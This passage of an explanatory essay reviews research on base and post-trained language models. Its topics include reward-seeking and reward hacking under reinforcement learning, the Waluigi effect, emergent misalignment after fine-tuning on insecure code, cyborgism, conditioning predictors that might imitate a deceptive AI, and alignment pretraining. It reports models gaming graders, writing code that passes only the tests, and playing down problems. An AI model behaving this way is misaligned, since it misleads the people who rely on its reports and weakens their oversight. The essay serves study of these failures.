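This finding concerns reinforcement learning in general, not only RLHF. OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, without safety training, and the graders in the documents were automatic. Højmark and colleagues also compared stages of one reinforcement learning run, not a base model with a released assistant, so their results may not apply to every run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect. OpenAI's training may have been longer or more varied, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why their results differed.

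Reward-seeking is also different from reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A model can learn to skip difficult software tests without reasoning about a grader. The two seem to be connected, though. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the paper behind the o3 results, reports an average gap in favor of the grader of 86 points for an open OpenAI model that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Reward hacking is common. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely write code that passes only the tests, or play down problems, in order to score well.

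### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 20% of its attempts at a task, and these attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. If a round of training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success rate, the share of attempts with reasoning about the grader rises to 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 23%. After ten rounds, it is 61%.

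A trait can spread like this without causing any of the success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small simulated policy whose reward depends only on the quality of its actions. Traits became more common if they tended to accompany good actions and rarer if they tended to accompany bad ones.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), developed a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures spread a trait, so that researchers can test what have so far been mostly qualitative arguments. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, offers one hypothesis to test, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick that passes one coding test is of little use elsewhere, but working out what the grader rewards may help everywhere, so each added environment gives the model more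 practice at it. In the simulations, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still become dominant if training was varied enough.

The toy model assumes that thinking about the grader gives an advantage on average, and that this skill carries over to new environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. Either assumption could fail. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic, which is not reward-seeking, also carries over well. Varied training might therefore produce general competence instead of reward-seeking, and only experiments can show how much of each it produces.

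Reinforcement learning can also spread good habits. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction into ordinary post-training. The resulting model outperformed a comparison model trained with the same compute on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks, and it was harder to steer toward harm. Its scores on tests of deception and reward hacking improved even when the extra training covered only one subject area. These results seriously weaken the claim that reinforcement learning is harmful in itself. Its effects seem to depend heavily on what the reward favors, although a reward-seeking model would also do well on a benchmark if it recognized that it was being tested.

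### The shoggoth and the Waluigi effect

Post-training may turn the whole network into an assistant, or it may make one character much more likely while leaving the others available. A well-known cartoon that began circulating on Twitter in late 2022 illustrates the second view. It shows a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, wearing a small smiley-face mask. The monster represents the base model, and the mask represents the friendly manner that RLHF adds.

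The cartoon implies that a base model is much larger and stranger than the assistant, and that post-training covers it up without changing it much. This fits how little compute OpenAI needed to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The cartoon also suggests that the monster has its own nature, probably a nasty one, but the simulator view doesn't support that. On that view, undoing post-training would reveal only other characters that the network can write.

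Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) argued that training a model to have some property makes one of those characters, the one with the opposite property, easier to bring out. Waluigi is the spiteful counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's video games. The idea came from janus, whose posts from February 2023 are collected on Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture. janus observed that a rebellious persona users had coaxed out of ChatGPT was more than the base model showing through. A base model can write anything, but this persona was defined by its contempt for ChatGPT's restrictions.

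Nardo's example is Bob, a character who insists that he hates croissants. To a model trained on human writing, it is plausible that Bob does hate them, but also that he loves them and lives under a regime that punishes anyone who admits it. The second reading is plausible because rules often appear in text near people who break them. A forum that bans talk of pink elephants, for example, has probably had trouble with it. Fiction also often pairs a hero with a villain who has the opposite traits, as *101 Dalmatians* pairs a kind couple who love dogs with Cruella de Vil. And the opposite character is easy to describe, because specifying honesty and politeness takes a lot of information but reversing them takes very little.

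Nardo argued that the pretender can say anything the sincere Bob would say, so no answer rules him out, but if Bob says even once that he loves croissants, the sincere Bob is ruled out for good. Nardo therefore expected long conversations to end with the model playing the pretender. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile toward some users, and in the examples Nardo had seen it never became friendly again. Nardo also argued that RLHF would not solve the problem, because the pretender gives the approved answers while people are watching and so earns the same reward as the sincere Bob.

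Readers soon found a mistake in the probabilities. Suppose the sincere character always says A, the pretender says A or B with equal chance, and the model initially gives each character a 50% probability. Each A doubles the odds that the character is sincere, so the chance of ever seeing a B is only 50%, however long the conversation lasts. Others defended Nardo by pointing out that a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. If only the last ten outputs fit, the pretender's probability never falls below 1 in 1,025, so a B will eventually appear. Nardo conceded that the change isn't inevitable, since a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever. The defense also gets weaker as models process more text at once, because each additional A that fits roughly halves the pretender's minimum probability.

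Nardo's argument for suspecting that RLHF makes the pretender more likely also has a gap. If the pretender and the sincere character give the same answers throughout training, they earn the same reward, so training favors neither. RLHF would then fail to remove the pretender, but it wouldn't make him more likely. Commenters also thought Bing's chatbot might have had little or no RLHF, which would make it a poor example of what RLHF does. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* (2023) adds that when a trait is simple and the training text already contains both it and its opposite, training for the trait doesn't necessarily make the opposite easier to elicit.

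### Emergent misalignment

A 2025 experiment tests both pictures. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned assistants to answer coding requests with code that contained security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then behaved in toxic and harmful ways on requests unrelated to code. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment, and it was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding assistant. It did not arise after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts framed as educational.

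The educational version is the most informative part because a teacher who shows students a security flaw is a different sort of person from a programmer who slips one into a client's software. The models seem to have learned what sort of character writes such answers, then played that character in other contexts. This fits Nardo's picture of a villain that is easy to elicit. It doesn't show that training the assistant to be good made the villain easier to elicit, because the researchers elicited it by training on bad behavior.

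On the shoggoth picture, fine-tuning would have worn the mask away. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* similarly argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes safety training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites a finding that the internal activity of misaligned models comes to resemble the base model's. In its own experiments, models that behaved better at the start deteriorated more, with a correlation of −0.60. That could be because they had more restraint to lose, or because a well-defined good character makes its opposite easier to learn. But if erosion were the only cause, the educational version should have done similar damage.

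The effect is less general than the first reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested four models, also large (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two from Qwen), and found worse behavior in all of them. The paper calls the versions it fine-tuned from "base" models, but they were already assistants.

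In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of true base models and their tuned versions in response to the test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning. Both sets of recordings helped to predict how badly a model would answer particular questions after that fine-tuning. Some of what determines which questions an assistant will answer badly therefore seems to be in place by the end of pretraining.

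More safety training suppresses the bad behaviour without fully removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Misaligned answers to the standard test questions almost disappeared, but they came back at a low rate when a prompt resembled the original coding data.

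## Can base models be used safely, and who has access to them?

A base model hasn't been trained to refuse requests, so using one safely requires some other safeguard. One well-known proposal relies on the user's restraint.

### Steering a base model by hand

*Cyborgism* (NicholasKees and janus, 2023) is a plan for speeding up research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A researcher works with a base model through a program called Loom, which janus wrote for GPT-3. Loom requests several continuations of the same text and displays them as branches of a tree. The researcher picks a promising branch, perhaps changes a few words, and requests more continuations from there. If a branch goes wrong, the researcher returns to an earlier point and tries another.

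janus usually generated fewer than five continuations at a time, though sometimes as many as a hundred, and seldom let the model write more than a paragraph before choosing again. Janus's own contributions were often just half a sentence or a single word. The largest tree ran to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch to about 300.

Choosing among continuations gives a person a surprising amount of control. Each choice among eight supplies up to three bits, because 2³ = 8, so a hundred choices can pick out one path among 2³⁰⁰. But this only works if the continuations differ, which is one reason janus used base models almost exclusively. If a tuned model gives the same continuation 99% of the time, all eight continuations will be identical about 92% of the time, leaving no choice to make.

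*The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), an introduction to the practice, suggests using a base model to produce many possible directions and a tuned model, which reasons better and invents fewer facts, to follow up the best of them. It warns that the method suits fiction better than scientific writing. A story can still work after an odd turn, but once a scientific paper contains one false claim, the model is likely to continue with more.

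NicholasKees and janus preferred cyborgism to building autonomous research assistants. GPT-3 lost coherence in long texts, strayed from the facts and didn't work steadily toward a goal. Building an autonomous assistant requires fixing these weaknesses, and they thought the fixes would supply what AI systems still lacked to take control from people. They also expected such assistants to become very useful only shortly before becoming dangerous. In cyborgism the human supplies the goals, so the model's preferences, if it has any, shouldn't direct the work.

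They admit that the plan might not help enough to matter. Much of the evidence was anecdotal, and janus wrote that GPT-3 had not directly helped much with alignment research, although it had taught janus a great deal about language models. The plan might also produce the agents it was supposed to avoid, because a record of a researcher's choices in Loom would be good training data for a model that makes those choices itself. Similarly, engineers can make a missile more accurate by improving its shape, but eventually they will want to install a computer that steers it.

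They worried most that other AI developers would use the tools to build more powerful systems sooner. They proposed to avoid public demonstrations, restrict access if necessary and abandon the project if the risk grew too great. They acknowledged that more effective tools would be harder to keep within the alignment community.

### Can a person keep up and stay in charge?

Readers of *Cyborgism* pointed to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a model instantly does a fraction *p* of a job, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Handing over half the work doubles the speed, and handing over 90% makes it ten times as fast. A researcher who reads and selects every paragraph still does a large share of the work, which limits the speedup. One critic doubted that the method would speed up research by even 50%, and expected agents to outcompete it.

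That objection has become stronger. Tuned agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and someone who has to approve each paragraph can't work that fast. The argument for not building capable agents has become weaker, since companies have built them anyway. Cyborgism still makes sense when variety matters more than speed, such as when searching for unusual ideas, or when a researcher wants to learn how base models behave.

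The human also may not be the only one steering. The model writes all the options, and a character in the text may pursue its own aims. Another reader asked how to tell whether a person had kept control, and got no clear test in reply. A third described becoming so absorbed that characters' remarks could hurt, and warned about losing sleep. janus agreed that the practice carries psychological risks and thought only resilient people should take it up, though seeing several continuations side by side had helped janus stay detached.

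NicholasKees and janus had argued that alignment researchers needn't worry about the offensive outputs that embarrass companies. Another objection was that such outputs can be a problem for research too, because a model that states without prompting that men are doctors and women are nurses may represent the world inaccurately.

### Predicting what people do

Base models are measurably better than tuned models at predicting human decisions, a task that requires no autonomy. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with tuned versions from the same developers, using 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds. In one game, a seller who profited from every sale described a product, and the buyer decided whether to believe the description. In other games, players divided money, negotiated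 a price, or chose whether to cooperate with a partner who might not.

The researchers gave each model the rules and the history so far, then recorded the probability it assigned to each possible decision. If a model gave "accept" a probability of 0.6 and "reject" 0.3, its predicted chance of acceptance was 0.6/0.9, or about 67%. They then calculated how closely these predictions tracked what people had done.

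The base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons, each covering one pair of models and one family of games. Base models still did better about five times as often as tuned models when both received identical prompts, so prompt format doesn't explain the result.

The tuned models were better at predicting one-round games, by 4.1 wins to 1, and choices between lotteries, by 2.2 to 1. They also did better in the first round of longer games. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart suggest that post-training shifts a model's predictions toward behavior people approve of, which fits simple decisions fairly well. Over several rounds, people retaliate and return favors, and base models predict this better.

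The number of wins doesn't show how large each advantage was, and the comparisons aren't fully independent because many of the models belong to the same few families. The people were also playing against language models, often without knowing it. But the advantage appeared in all 23 model families, which makes it one of the best-supported reasons to prefer a base model. Using a base model this way is also fairly safe, since the researcher needs only a probability and the model doesn't have to write or carry out a plan.

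### Asking a predictor for future research

If a base model can predict what people will do, it might also predict research they haven't done yet. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a pretrained model as a predictor of the text its developers' collection process would pick up. On this view, a prompt is evidence about the world. The model infers from a document's opening what kind of world would contain it, and continues the text accordingly.

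If the prompt is a web page dated one year from now with the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", a weak model will probably write a bland essay. When Hubinger and colleagues tried the heading without a date on text-davinci-003, a tuned model, it generated a claim that no single solution exists, followed by generalities. The prompt becomes dangerous when a model is good enough to estimate where a real solution might have come from.

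Suppose this model assigns a 1 in 100,000 probability to people solving the problem within the year, and a 1 in 10,000 probability to a deceptive, superhuman AI existing and publishing a false solution to manipulate its readers. If the prompt leads the model to treat the document as real, and these are the only two explanations, the AI is ten times as likely to be the author. An accurate predictor would then imitate the deceptive AI about 91% of the time. If the prompt had described a modest result that people had a 1 in 10 chance of producing, that share would be about 0.1%.

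This can happen even if the predictor has no hostile aims, which fits the simulator view's distinction between a model and its characters. It can also happen if the predictor isn't superhuman. Nobody should follow the advice of a human expert who is trying to write exactly what a deceptive superintelligence would write, and the same goes for a model of similar ability.

One remedy is to describe a world with less AI. The prompt might include news reports of a disaster that destroyed the world's chip factories, or of a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survived. These reports make it less likely that someone will build a superintelligence before the document appears, but one might already exist and have faked the reports. If the model gives that possibility a probability of 1 in 10,000, for example, then any prompt with a lower probability is unsafe.

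Training only on older text would lower the limit, because a superintelligence was less likely to exist in the past, but it would waste much of the available data. Developers could instead remove AI-written text, hoping the model would learn never to predict an AI author. But they would have trouble finding all of it, and a superintelligence could manipulate people into writing what it wanted. A prompt could also describe a world in which companies build AI by a safe method, but its writer would need a good idea of what that method is.

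Dividing the research into many short tasks would keep each prompt plausible. But the researcher couldn't feed the results of one task into the next, because a year of research that appears overnight would look suspicious. The risk also accumulates with each run. If each run independently has a 1% chance of predicting a deceptive AI, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred runs will.

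Hubinger and colleagues expect these methods to fail for anything beyond what a conceivable human society could produce. Within that limit, they suggest making prompts gradually more ambitious and stopping when the answers no longer improve, since asking for more than a model can deliver adds risk without benefit. They also point out that an accurate predictor is most likely to predict dangerous AI when dangerous AI really is likely, so without a remedy the method is least safe in the situations where people need it most.

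Another problem is that predictions can change outcomes when people act on them. If a model forecasts a fall in a share price, traders who follow it can cause the fall by selling. A predictor that took this effect into account could improve its accuracy by steering events toward outcomes that are easy to predict. Pretraining neither rewards such steering nor teaches a model to ignore the effect.

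Hubinger and colleagues still judged careful conditioning to be the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from a language model. Their argument assumes that the model has become a predictor and that it weighs unlikely explanations well. Both assumptions need testing, and the bland reply from text-davinci-003 is very weak evidence about either.

### Changing what the model learns from

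Developers can also change pretraining to make the model more likely to behave well. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) got the best overall results from a method called conditional training. A program scores each sentence in the training text, for example on how offensive it is, and puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learns to predict the text and the markers together. Developers then start each prompt with the "good" marker. The model still learns from the bad sentences but is much less likely to write similar ones.

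The models were tiny even for 2023, with 124 million parameters. Conditional training cut their average toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of the chance that a text is toxic, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with the same markers reduced toxicity much less. Removing the worst documents from the training text scored better than conditional training on only one of three tests, the one for Python code style. A user who controls the whole prompt could presumably start it with the bad marker, so the method seems better suited to preventing accidents than deliberate misuse.

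*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied a different influence on models, the descriptions of AI in their training text. It compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on roughly 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

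Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers included multiple-choice questions late in training to make the format familiar. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and presented 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers varied the wording and order of the options to reduce the effect of the format.

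The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first group of scenarios, but not those in the second.

| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

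Adding examples of good AI behavior to the training text worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and the benefit extended to scenarios that the added documents hadn't covered. In effect, the examples made the model more likely to simulate a well-behaved AI. Hubinger and colleagues had considered using the prompt to do this.

The benefit also persisted after post-training, which used the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO for all four versions. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. The version with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training.

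Developers may not need to repeat all of pretraining. When researchers added the good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. The good examples lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

As with the shutdown questionnaires, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does over a long task with real tools. The post-training also included no reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would persist after the kind of training that made o3 more reward-seeking. The good examples also didn't prevent emergent misalignment. The results are promising for a cheap addition to post-training, but they don't show that a base model doesn't need post-training.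 Because tuned assistants wrote the synthetic documents, even the improved base models depend partly on post-training.

### The withdrawal of code-davinci-002

Researchers who depend on a company for a base model can lose it at short notice. On Monday, March 20, 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut off its Codex models, including code-davinci-002, that Thursday. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, described Codex as a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for code, though people used it for many other things. janus called code-davinci-002 the GPT-3.5 base model and had used it to develop original ideas. Its withdrawal also removed the proper baseline for studying text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

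AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* found 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. Without the original model, other researchers could no longer check those results. If a newer model gave different results, they couldn't tell whether the cause was the change of model or an error in the paper. Willison thought giving three days' notice was a major strategic mistake because it undermined developers' confidence in OpenAI.

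An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Codex had always been a free, limited beta, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). After the complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would keep supporting Codex for researchers, who had to apply. AI Snake Oil objected that OpenAI had not explained who would qualify or how long access would last.

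Existing customers of Microsoft's cloud service could still use the GPT-3.5 base model until June 14, 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*. *Researchers and writers can apply for proxy access* invited AI safety researchers and creative writers to apply to use the model through an intermediary. Later in 2023, OpenAI announced two new base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, but described them as GPT-3 models, so they didn't replace the GPT-3.5 base model.

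### Who shares base models in 2026

Researchers now get most of their base models from developers who publish the weights. The 23 families in the study of human decisions include Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, DeepSeek, Falcon, SmolLM and OLMo. Qwen accounted for 97 of the 235 comparisons, so a change in Alibaba's policy could affect a large share of this research. Tice and colleagues have also released their models and training documents. Developers that have released base models in the past may not do so for their newest or largest models.

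OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to the weights of their leading models and say this helps prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). OpenAI's offer to academics, made in July 2026, didn't include the weights and training data that many AI researchers had requested. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes grants of up to $1,000 in credits, which researchers can spend only on publicly available models.

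If a developer already publishes a tuned model's weights, publishing the base version probably adds little risk, because anyone with the tuned weights can easily remove most of the model's refusals, as FAR.AI's experiment showed. Publishing the base version also helps research a lot, because outsiders need both versions to find out what post-training changed.

The risk is greater for a leading model whose weights are still private. Once a company publishes weights, it can't recall them or monitor how people use the model. It could instead let approved researchers query the base model on its own servers and see the probabilities of possible next tokens. That would be enough for many tests of calibration and for predicting human decisions, but not for studying the model's internal activity. The company would have to watch closely for misuse. It would also need to set clear rules about who qualifies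 and commit to keeping the model available until a specific date, both of which researchers lacked in 2023.
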